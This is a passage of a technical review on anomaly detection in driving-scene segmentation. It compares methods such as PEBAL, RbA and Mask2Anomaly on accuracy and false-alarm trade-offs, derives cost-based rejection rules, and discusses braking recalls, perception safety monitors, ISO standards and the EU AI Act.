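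Their alternative, AnomalyMix, cuts objects out of COCO photographs and pastes them into Cityscapes images. The pasted pixels count as anomalies and the rest keep their usual labels, so every outlier image also trains the normal classes. Tian and colleagues used 297 COCO images. The variety of objects made little difference. With a single COCO class, AP on Lost & Found averaged 53.6% over six random seeds, compared with 57.9% with three quarters of the classes. The spread between seeds was about three points.

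### Changing the whole network or its final block

The entropy method retrains all 137.1 million parameters of the segmenter. PEBAL, the method Tian and colleagues propose, fine-tunes only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million. It adds an output for "anomaly" and combines the energy-margin loss with a loss that lets the network abstain from choosing a normal class. For a normal pixel with correct class y, the second loss is

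−log(q_y + q_anomaly / a), where a = E²

Here q stands for the output probabilities and E for the energy. The printed formula uses logits, but these can be negative, so probabilities are probably meant. Suppose a road pixel gets 0.2 for road and 0.7 for anomaly. With an energy of −12, *a* is 144 and the loss is 1.59, while with an energy of −2, *a* is 4 and the loss is 0.98. The loss therefore penalizes abstaining more on pixels that look normal.

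Tian and colleagues report that PEBAL lowered mIoU on Cityscapes by 0.2 to 0.7 points for the two segmenters below. The detection columns give AP, with FPR95 in brackets, for the energy score before fine-tuning and for PEBAL afterwards.

| Segmenter | mIoU before | Lost & Found, before | Lost & Found, after | Road Anomaly, before | Road Anomaly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 90.3% | 16.1% (41.8%) | 58.8% (4.8%) | 19.5% (70.2%) | 45.1% (44.6%) |
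| ResNet-101 | 80.3% | 25.8% (32.3%) | 59.8% (6.5%) | 24.4% (63.4%) | 62.4% (28.3%) |

This is a large improvement in detection for a small loss of mIoU. However, the ten-point difference between the segmenters' starting mIoUs may be inflated. The first network's training split held out different cities from the standard split, so the network may have trained on some of the images used to test it. If it did, its loss of mIoU on new streets may also differ from the measured loss. The same architecture reached 81.8% with the standard split and a simpler training recipe.

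The entropy method reached an AP of 41.3% on Lost & Found with the wide residual network, well above the energy score but below PEBAL. Tian and colleagues don't give its mIoU, so we can't tell from this comparison whether retraining the whole network reduced accuracy more than fine-tuning one block. The entropy method did better than PEBAL in a comparison in *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023), with an average AP over six test sets of 69.0% against 48.9%. Much of that gap came from one set of road obstacles, on which the entropy method scored 85.1% and PEBAL scored 5.0%.

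### Adding a branch to a frozen segmenter

RPL leaves the segmenter's weights untouched and trains an extra module to detect anomalies. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) reports an mIoU of 90.94% both before and after training, whichever outliers were used.

The mIoU had to stay the same because it depends only on the class labels, which come from the frozen segmenter. The new module supplies only the anomaly score, so mIoU would be unchanged even if the module learned nothing. The unchanged figure confirms that the design works as intended, but it doesn't measure how many normal pixels the detector flags. On one set of varied anomalies, RPL flagged 18.1% of normal pixels at the threshold where it detected 95% of anomalous ones.

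The same reasoning applies to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. If a separate module reads a frozen detector's features and only adds an out-of-distribution score to each box, the boxes and their classes stay the same. A system that then discards high-scoring boxes can still miss real cars and people.

### Segmenters that classify whole regions

RbA and Mask2Anomaly build on Mask2Former, a segmentation model that proposes regions and then classifies them. It uses 100 learned vectors, called object queries, each of which produces a mask and a set of class probabilities. To score a pixel for a class, the model multiplies each query's mask value at that pixel by the query's probability for that class, then sums the products over all queries.

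Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that most classes had one query that specialised in them. A pixel inside a car then gets a high score from the car query and almost nothing from the others. A pixel on the edge between a car and the road gets moderate scores from two queries, and an unfamiliar object ideally gets none. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this pattern by adding up the scores after passing each through the tanh function, which limits it to 1, and taking the negative:

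| Pixel | Class scores | 1 minus the top score | RbA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | 1 for car | 0 | −0.76 |
| Edge of a car | 0.5 for car, 0.5 for road | 0.5 | −0.92 |
| Unknown object | 0.05 for car, 0.05 for road | 0.95 | −0.10 |

A score based only on the top class gives a pixel on the edge between two known classes an intermediate anomaly score. RbA correctly treats the pixel as normal because the two classes together account for it. This removes a common source of false alarms without training on outliers.

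Nayal and colleagues then fine-tuned the small layers that produce the masks and classes, 0.21% of the parameters, on Cityscapes images with pasted objects. The added loss lowers the class scores of the pasted pixels, while the usual losses preserve the normal classes. They compared the result with other methods that started from the same trained Mask2Former. The first row shows the network before fine-tuning, scored by its largest class score:

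| Method | mIoU | Road Anomaly, AP (FPR95) | Lost & Found, AP (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.25% | 77.3% (16.9%) | 58.5% (22.1%) |
| PEBAL | 75.32% | 79.0% (7.2%) | 62.7% (25.6%) |
| DenseHybrid | 80.27% | 78.6% (12.3%) | 36.9% (21.1%) |
| RbA | 82.20% | 85.4% (6.9%) | 70.8% (6.3%) |

RbA's gain over the first row comes from both a better scoring method and fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, RbA's AP was 78.5% on Road Anomaly and 61.0% on Lost & Found, so fine-tuning added seven and ten points, respectively.

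PEBAL lost 6.9 points of mIoU here, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 in its original tests. One possible reason is that its energy loss was designed for ordinary logits. In Mask2Former, a pixel with a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the other 18 has an energy of −3.03, and a pixel with a score of 0 for every class has an energy of −2.94. Forcing a wide gap between such similar energies would require large changes to the scores. The result is a good reason to check PEBAL's effect on the labels when transferring it to a new architecture, but it doesn't show that PEBAL always reduces accuracy this much. In the bad-weather test by Gao and colleagues, a segmenter trained with PEBAL scored only 1.3 points below the standard one.

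Mask2Anomaly changes more of the segmenter. Mask2Former normally lets each query look only at the region it has already selected, which can leave an anomaly in the background unnoticed. Rai and colleagues add a second attention step that covers the rest of the image. They also fine-tune the network with pasted objects and a contrastive loss. With *f* for the anomaly score, 1 minus the top class score, the loss is ½f² for a normal pixel and ½ · max(0, 0.75 − f)² for a pasted one. A normal pixel with a score of 0.1 then adds 0.005, and a pasted pixel with a score of 0.3 adds 0.10. (Their paper and its earlier version, *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), print minus the top class score in place of *f*. That would penalise confident, correct labels on normal pixels, so it is probably a mistake in the formula.)

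The third change affects only the anomaly score. Mask2Anomaly sets a pixel's score to zero unless the pixel lies in a region that the segmenter confidently classifies as road or as a countable object, such as a car. This removes many false alarms in trees, buildings and sky. But a crate also scores zero if the segmenter mistakes it for vegetation or if it lies on a pavement labelled as such, so no threshold can recover it.

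### A comparison with the same outliers

De Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned Mask2Anomaly, RPL and RbA with the original code and settings of each. They used pasted COCO objects in one set of runs and generated ones in another. The table shows mIoU on Cityscapes for both, and AP before and after training with pasted objects:

| Method | mIoU before | mIoU, pasted objects | mIoU, generated objects | AP, Lost & Found | AP, Road Anomaly |
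|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 78.29% | 78.34% | 78.33% | 36.8% → 64.5% | 55.7% → 78.9% |
| RPL | 90.94% | 90.94% | 90.94% | 1.6% → 58.4% | 15.0% → 59.2% |
| RbA | 82.25% | 82.15% | 82.17% | 61.0% → 70.9% | 78.4% → 83.4% |

RbA's mIoU fell by 0.10 points, which is about as large as the standard deviation of 0.09 that Nayal and colleagues found over five runs with the same settings. Mask2Anomaly's mIoU rose by only 0.05. Neither change is evidence of a real effect on mIoU, but the gains in AP are far too large to be noise.

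RPL's gain of 57 points on Lost & Found probably overstates what its training achieves, because the baseline AP is only 1.6%. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the plain energy score reached 16.1% with a segmenter of similar mIoU. The three methods also use different segmenters, so the table is useful for checking what each method loses but does not rank them reliably.

The generated objects come from a procedure called POC, which selects a region of the road, uses an image generator to draw an object there, and outlines the object with a second model. These objects fit the scene's lighting and scale better than pasted ones. On Lost & Found, the generated objects raised AP further for all three methods, to 73.0%, 69.2% and 78.9% in the order of the table. But on a set of more varied scenes, RPL's AP fell from 78.3% with pasted objects to 68.0% with generated ones, so making objects realistic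 in one kind of street did not improve detection in every setting.

De Jorge and colleagues also inserted the same 25 kinds of object into test images from Cityscapes, IDD, which shows less orderly traffic, and ACDC, which shows bad weather and night scenes. Mask2Anomaly, trained with pasted objects, flagged 0.5% of normal pixels on Cityscapes, 1.0% on IDD and 6.2% on ACDC. The inserted objects' anomaly scores stayed high throughout, but normal pixels scored higher as conditions moved away from Cityscapes, and the night sky was one area with high scores. The network had flagged 26.7% of normal ACDC pixels before outlier training, so the training didn't create this problem. De Jorge and colleagues measured mIoU only on Cityscapes, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning changed the labels the network assigned in bad weather.

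Inserted objects can also be labelled as new classes. De Jorge and colleagues trained three segmenters on Cityscapes images with six kinds of generated animal inserted, each with its own label. The models' mIoU on Cityscapes was 0.9 to 2.3 points higher than with ordinary training. On real photographs of animals, Segmenter reached an mIoU of 92.4%, but DeepLabv3+ reached only 30.4%. This approach gives the system more information than flagging an object as unknown, but it covers only the animals that developers anticipate.

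### Losses that come before fine-tuning

Nayal and colleagues also tested which part of Mask2Former to fine-tune. All versions start from the network with an mIoU of 82.25%:

| Part fine-tuned | Share of parameters | mIoU | AP, Road Anomaly | AP, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100% | 80.81% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| Pixel decoder | 4.66% | 81.59% | 75.8% | 69.8% |
| Transformer decoder and output layers | 1.93% | 80.24% | 85.1% | 72.6% |
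| Output layers only | 0.21% | 82.20% | 85.4% | 70.8% |

Changing fewer parameters usually reduced segmentation accuracy less, but not always. Fine-tuning the transformer decoder lowered mIoU by two points, more than fine-tuning the whole network did, although it changes only a fiftieth of the parameters. The decoder's layers refine the object queries, and every mask and class score depends on those queries.

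The share of training images that contain a pasted object also matters. Over five runs, mIoU averaged 82.28% when 5% of images had an object, 82.15% at 10% (the setting Nayal and colleagues chose), and 81.27% at 40%. AP on Road Anomaly peaked at 85.7% when 20% of images had an object and then declined, so the heaviest exposure worsened both segmentation and detection. As with the loss weight λ in image classification, "no loss of accuracy" partly reflects a setting that the researchers chose to preserve accuracy.

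RbA's choice of architecture had already caused a further loss of clean accuracy. It uses one transformer decoder layer, while the standard Mask2Former has nine. Nayal and colleagues found that adding layers raised mIoU on Cityscapes but lowered AP and increased false alarms on Road Anomaly. With more layers, the network drew masks more accurately but made more errors in classifying them. Better masks raise mIoU, but anomaly detection depends more on the class scores.

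The network that scored 82.25% before fine-tuning had therefore already lost some accuracy on normal classes in exchange for better detection. Fine-tuning then caused almost no further loss. To measure the full loss, a developer who replaces a nine-layer segmenter with RbA would need to compare the final mIoU with that of the nine-layer network.

### A third decoder for sensitivity

*Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) adds a third decoder to the segmentation model ContMAV. One existing decoder labels the known classes, and the other gives familiar pixels long feature vectors and unfamiliar pixels short ones. The new sensitivity decoder uses features from three levels of the shared encoder to estimate how likely each pixel is to be unknown. It has fewer than one million of the network's 28 million parameters.

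The idea is that an unfamiliar object may leave small irregularities in texture that the other two decoders smooth away. This decoder's training loss is an ordinary cross-entropy that separates normal pixels from pasted patches and unlabelled areas, so it doesn't measure those irregularities directly. The decoder is in effect an outlier classifier with access to fine detail. Unlike in RPL, all three decoders train together with the encoder, so mIoU can rise or fall.

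| | ContMAV, original | ContMAV, reproduced | With all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, Cityscapes | 71.10% | 69.28% | 69.88% |
| mIoU, BDD-Anomaly | 62.28% | 56.12% | 56.68% |
| AUROC, BDD-Anomaly | | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| FPR95, BDD-Anomaly | | 67.4% | 64.9% |

BDD-Anomaly contains driving scenes with anomalous objects in varied weather. The new method improved on every figure from the reproduced ContMAV baseline. But both the reproduction and the new method score below the published ContMAV results on both datasets. The new method is 1.2 points lower on Cityscapes and 5.6 lower on BDD-Anomaly. Varvarigos and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training schedule, augmentation and hardware, so a better-trained baseline might reduce the new method's gain.

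Only part of the gain comes from the new decoder. The full model also uses different losses for the known classes. When Varvarigos and colleagues added only the sensitivity decoder, mIoU on Cityscapes rose by 0.23 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another. In the first comparison, AUROC on BDD-Anomaly rose by 0.5 points, about a fifth of the total improvement. They report no repeated runs or error bars, and differences this small could come from the random starting weights. The results are consistent with the decoder slightly improving detection without harming performance on the known classes.

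One weakness of the final score is that it depends on what else is in the image. The method rescales each decoder's score within every image so that the lowest pixel gets 0 and the highest gets 1, so even a street with nothing unusual in it has pixels with the maximum score from each decoder. The method then takes a weighted average in which the sensitivity decoder counts for a quarter. The threshold of 0.99 limits the resulting false alarms, because a pixel must score above 0.96 on sensitivity and almost as high or higher on the other two. But a flag could still appear or disappear when another object enters the frame.

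### What an average mIoU can hide

The score is averaged over 19 classes, so RbA's loss of 0.10 points is equivalent to a loss of 1.9 points on a single class. It could also be the net result of larger losses on some classes and gains on others. PEBAL's loss of 6.9 points on Mask2Former adds up to 132 points over all classes. That could mean a loss of about seven points on each class, or the complete loss of one class and large losses on others. A developer would respond very differently to these two cases.

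Rare classes are the most likely to lose accuracy during fine-tuning. Nayal and colleagues tested how independent the object queries are by removing every query except the one that specialised in a given class. Most classes were hardly affected, but accuracy fell for rare ones such as train, truck and bus, which also depend on other queries. RbA's loss lowers all class scores on pasted objects, including scores that are already weak, so it might reduce the contributions of these other queries first. Testing this would require comparing the IoU of each class before and after fine-tuning.

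The mIoU also doesn't measure what happens when the system acts on the anomaly score. Rai and colleagues therefore use open-IoU, which sets the threshold to find 95% of anomalous pixels and then recalculates the IoU of the known classes. Suppose a person occupies 100 pixels of an image. The segmenter labels 80 of them correctly and also labels ten pixels outside the person as person, for an IoU of 80/110, or 73%. If the detector flags 16 of the 80 correct pixels as anomalous, 64 remain and the IoU falls to 58%. If it also fails to flag five pixels of a crate that the segmenter has labelled as person, the IoU falls to 64/115, or 56%. An ideal detector would leave the IoU at 73%.

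Pixel averages also hide missed anomalies, because large objects contribute most of the pixels. A component-level F1 score counts whole objects instead. If a detector finds six of ten objects and also flags eight regions that match none, its F1 is 12/(12 + 4 + 8), or 50%. On the anomaly track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, RbA had a pixel-level AP of 90.9% but a mean F1 of 46.8%, and the entropy method scored 85.5% and 28.7%, respectively.

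## Where should a safety-relevant system set the threshold?

A stricter threshold misses fewer unfamiliar objects but flags more ordinary scenes. The best setting depends on how often anomalies occur and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Rare anomalies make most alarms false

Suppose a camera records 1,000 anomalous frames and 999,000 normal ones, an anomaly rate of 0.1%. A detector that finds 95% of the anomalous frames and flags 5% of the normal ones would do well on most benchmarks. Here it raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real.

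On a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous frames, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real, although its AUROC and FPR95 would be unchanged. At 30 frames per second, a million frames last about nine hours, and the detector would raise three false alarms every two seconds. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of normal frames and still find 95% of the anomalous ones.

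Counting frames overstates the number of separate events, because successive frames are not independent. A crate that stays in view for two seconds appears in 60 frames, so the 1,000 anomalous frames might show only 17 objects. False alarms cluster too, since a shadow that looks unfamiliar in one frame will probably look unfamiliar in the next.

A system can wait for several alarms in a row before it acts, but this helps much less when errors persist from one frame to the next. Requiring three consecutive alarms would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.0125% if frames were independent, but only to about 4% if each false alarm had a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. Misses can also persist, so a detector that finds 95% of anomalous frames may miss one object in 20 for as long as it is in view. Needless interventions per hour and missed objects are therefore more useful measures than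 error rates per frame.

### What needless alarms have cost

A car may respond to an alarm by braking suddenly, which can cause a crash if another vehicle is close behind. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several cases of needless braking by collision-avoidance and cruise-control systems. These cases don't concern OOD detection, so they illustrate the danger of a false alarm but not how well OOD detectors perform.

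NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. The agency reviewed 475 reports that may relate to the problem, three of which alleged a crash. In a separate investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord, NHTSA received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Honda suggested some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. Many complainants said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal.

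Unnecessary slowing can also be fairly harmless. NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints, none of which reported a crash (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), the cars slowed while using driver-assistance features, and emergency braking was not involved. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025 after software updates. NHTSA closed the case because it saw no significant risk of rear-end collisions.

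Tuning meant to prevent frontal crashes apparently made rear-end crashes more likely in Hyundai vehicles. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) reports that Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles and described the camera software that predicts frontal crashes as "conservatively tuned". The company found 376 reports related to the system over 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely had hit the Hyundai from behind.

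Changing the threshold won't prevent every false alarm. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes trucks that could brake for objects in the next lane because their software had lost the setting for the radar's position.

A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from complaint counts, because many drivers never report an event and the counts don't include distance driven. The counts also leave out the collisions that the same systems prevented.

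In medicine, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) compared breast screening before and after clinics introduced software that marks suspicious areas. Afterward, radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer, down from 90.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. They found 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, but that difference could be due to chance. The software looked for signs of cancer, not unfamiliar images, but its users faced the same kind of trade-off.

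### A rejection rule from three costs

Let M be the cost of accepting an anomaly and W the cost of accepting a wrong label on a normal input. F is the cost of an unnecessary fallback, such as braking or asking a person to check a normal input. Suppose that, given everything the system can observe, an input has probability π of being an anomaly. If it is normal, its label has probability e of being wrong. The expected costs are

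accept: π · M + (1 − π) · e · W

fall back: (1 − π) · F

A fallback on an anomaly costs nothing here because it is the right response. A fallback on a normal input always costs F, even if it happens to prevent a wrong label. The system should fall back when accepting would cost more. Dividing both sides by 1 − π gives the rule: fall back if

M · π/(1 − π) + W · e > F

The fraction π/(1 − π) is the odds that the input is an anomaly. With M = 100, W = 20 and F = 1, the rule gives these decisions:

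| Input | Odds of an anomaly | Chance of a wrong label | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Accept |
| Crate-like object | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.2 | Fall back |
| Car or truck | 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.1 | Fall back |
| Slightly odd, slightly unclear car | 0.006 | 0.03 | 1.2 | Fall back |

The last input would pass two separate thresholds, because its odds of being an anomaly are below 1/100 and its chance of a wrong label is below 1/20. But the expected loss from the two risks combined is still greater than the loss from using the fallback.

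Without anomalies, the first term disappears and the system should fall back when e exceeds F/W. This is Chow's rule, the classical rule for when a classifier should abstain. In the example, it rejects every label with less than 95% confidence, if the confidence is calibrated. If wrong labels on normal inputs do no harm, the second term disappears and the system becomes a pure OOD detector with a threshold of F/M on the odds.

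*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that a rule of this form is optimal when a system may reject both unfamiliar inputs and normal inputs that it would probably mislabel. Under this rule, the system needs more confidence to label a less familiar input. With the costs above, it needs 95.5% confidence for an input with anomaly odds of 0.001, and 98% for one with odds of 0.006.

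In the million-frame example, about 53 normal frames trigger an alarm for every anomalous frame that does. If we ignore wrong labels, acting on these alarms is worthwhile only if a missed anomaly is more than 53 times as harmful as an unnecessary fallback. Even then, a stricter threshold might be better, because the weakest alarms are less likely to be real than the average alarm.

### Estimating the probabilities

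Developers can't measure π reliably. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they can determine a detector's false-alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because they have no representative data from outside the system's intended scope. Simpler checks can be easier to quantify. For example, if half of all out-of-scope use happens outside the system's intended country and a location check catches 99% of that use, the check alone detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

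Narasimhan and his co-authors replaced the true probabilities in the rule with existing scores. Half of their test images were unfamiliar, and they weighted accepting an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as accepting a wrong label. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the area was 0.318 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 0.223 for one of their combinations of scores. With ImageNet and photographs of faces, the same combination scored 0.337, worse than the MSP's 0.241. The rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, but poor estimates of them can make it perform worse than a simple confidence threshold.

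The choice of score also depends on how common anomalies are. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared how well different scores separate correctly labelled images from everything a system should reject:

| AUROC | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled against unfamiliar images | 91.0% | 92.1% |
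| Correctly labelled against wrongly labelled images | 90.4% | 82.1% |

If every image the system should reject counts equally, energy has the higher overall AUROC only when at least 89% of those images are unfamiliar. These networks mislabel 19% of normal images, so if 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar, they make up only about 0.5% of what the system should reject. Energy can still be the better choice if missing an unfamiliar image is especially harmful.

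Xia and Bouganis propose a score called SIRC, which starts from the softmax confidence and lowers it when a second score indicates unusual features. One version raised the AUROC for unfamiliar images from 91.0% to 92.6%, while its ability to find wrong labels fell by less than 0.2 points.

### When a loss of clean accuracy is worth paying

Suppose that retraining lowers accuracy on normal inputs by Δa and raises the share of anomalies detected by Δd, with the same false-alarm rate as before. If a share r of all inputs are anomalies, retraining reduces the total cost when

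r · Δd · M > (1 − r) · Δa · W

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 41.96% to 6.63% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.07 points. At those rates, in a million images of which 0.1% are anomalies, retraining would prevent about 353 misses and add about 700 wrong labels. Retraining would be worthwhile if a missed anomaly does more than twice as much harm as a wrong label.

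Now suppose that a tenth of the normal images are noisy. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by 14.78 points, so retraining would add about 15,400 wrong labels. Retraining would then be worthwhile only if a missed anomaly were more than 44 times as harmful as a wrong label. A developer who measured only clean accuracy would underestimate this break-even ratio by a factor of about 22.

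The calculation assumes that real anomalies are as easy to detect as the test images and that the system accepts all the additional wrong labels. It also compares outlier exposure with the MSP, and retraining would offer less improvement over a better post-hoc detector. A separate detection branch on a frozen network adds no wrong labels, so developers should try one before they give up any accuracy.

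Errors covered by a single value of W can also differ greatly in seriousness. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that reads road signs. Mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. If retraining mainly adds less serious errors, the developer can accept a larger loss of accuracy.

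### Judging a monitor by its effect on the system

A safety monitor is a component that decides whether the system should trust a model's output. To evaluate one, Guerin and colleagues score each outcome for safety and for progress on the system's task, and compute three averages:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score of a perfect model minus the score with the monitor.
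- Availability cost is the task score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard the model would cause without a monitor. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the classifier mislabelled 600, and the detector rejected 200 of these and 300 correctly labelled images. If every wrong label is equally hazardous, the safety gain is 0.02, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.03.

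The result can look very different when researchers count accidents instead of model errors. Guerin and his co-authors simulated a car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and lost pixels:

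| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside, as measured by the detector's errors. But it prevented only about four of the eight accidents, and the car spent 80% less time driving.

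The loss of availability is so large partly because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, whereas a real car could drive on. But the test left out the rear-end crashes that needless braking can cause, because the simulated car stopped instantly and only collisions with the pedestrian counted as accidents.

False alarms can reduce safety even when nothing is following the vehicle. Guerin and his co-authors also tested a monitor that checks possible emergency landing zones for a drone. When they scored each zone separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they scored the zone the drone finally selected, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. Rejecting a good zone may leave only worse ones, or force the drone to open its parachute wherever it is.

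*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used all three of these measures to evaluate a driving monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues for testing monitors within the complete system, for example by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor.

### Should a monitor look for errors or for unfamiliar inputs?

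*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch the model's errors, wherever they come from. It calls an input out-of-model-scope if the model gets it wrong. This definition removes the need to decide how much an image must change before it counts as OOD. In one of the paper's examples, a change in brightness lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct labels for every error it caught.

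They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every normal one. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests, because those errors were on normal images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images showed known classes under changed conditions or attack. Comparing monitors by how well they detected OOD images also failed to identify the ones best at finding errors.

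This argument is much stronger when OOD inputs are rare, and they were common in these tests. Suppose a classifier with 94% accuracy on normal inputs receives a million inputs, of which 0.1% are OOD. It misclassifies 59,940 normal inputs. Even if all 1,000 OOD inputs also count as errors, a perfect OOD detector would catch only 1.6% of the total.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is OOD. But counting all errors equally can hide the most dangerous ones. If missing an anomaly does 100 times as much harm as a wrong label, missing the 1,000 anomalies in the example would do more harm than all 59,940 errors on normal inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by the number of errors it catches could pick one that misses unknown objects.

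A model can also produce a correct output by luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) draws on guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which treats a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation as separate targets for monitoring. The paper proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are missing, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence. It calls such inputs out-of-model-scope, a term Guérin also uses, but Guérin counts any input with a correct prediction as within scope.

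Different kinds of monitor can work together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three monitors on a vision-based landing system whose detector made errors on about 20% of images. One checked for the intended operating conditions, one for OOD inputs and one for likely model errors. Together they correctly rejected about half of the sources of error but reduced availability by about 0.3, which is roughly three needless rejections for every useful one. That might be acceptable if a pilot can take over, but not if the aircraft has no other way to land.

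### What standards and the law require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or sensing is inadequate for the situation. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, set acceptance criteria and show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components in vehicles, including their safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. Neither document sets a general minimum for accuracy or a maximum for false alarms, so developers have to derive both from the hazards of their own system.

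Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers can achieve through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but developers must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

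The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they add AI provisions to those rules.

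Article 15 does not specify whether developers should measure accuracy before or after rejection, so a developer could declare 91%, 94% or 95.8% for the 10,000-image classifier. Buyers would also need the share of normal inputs the classifier rejects to know how often the system will fall back.
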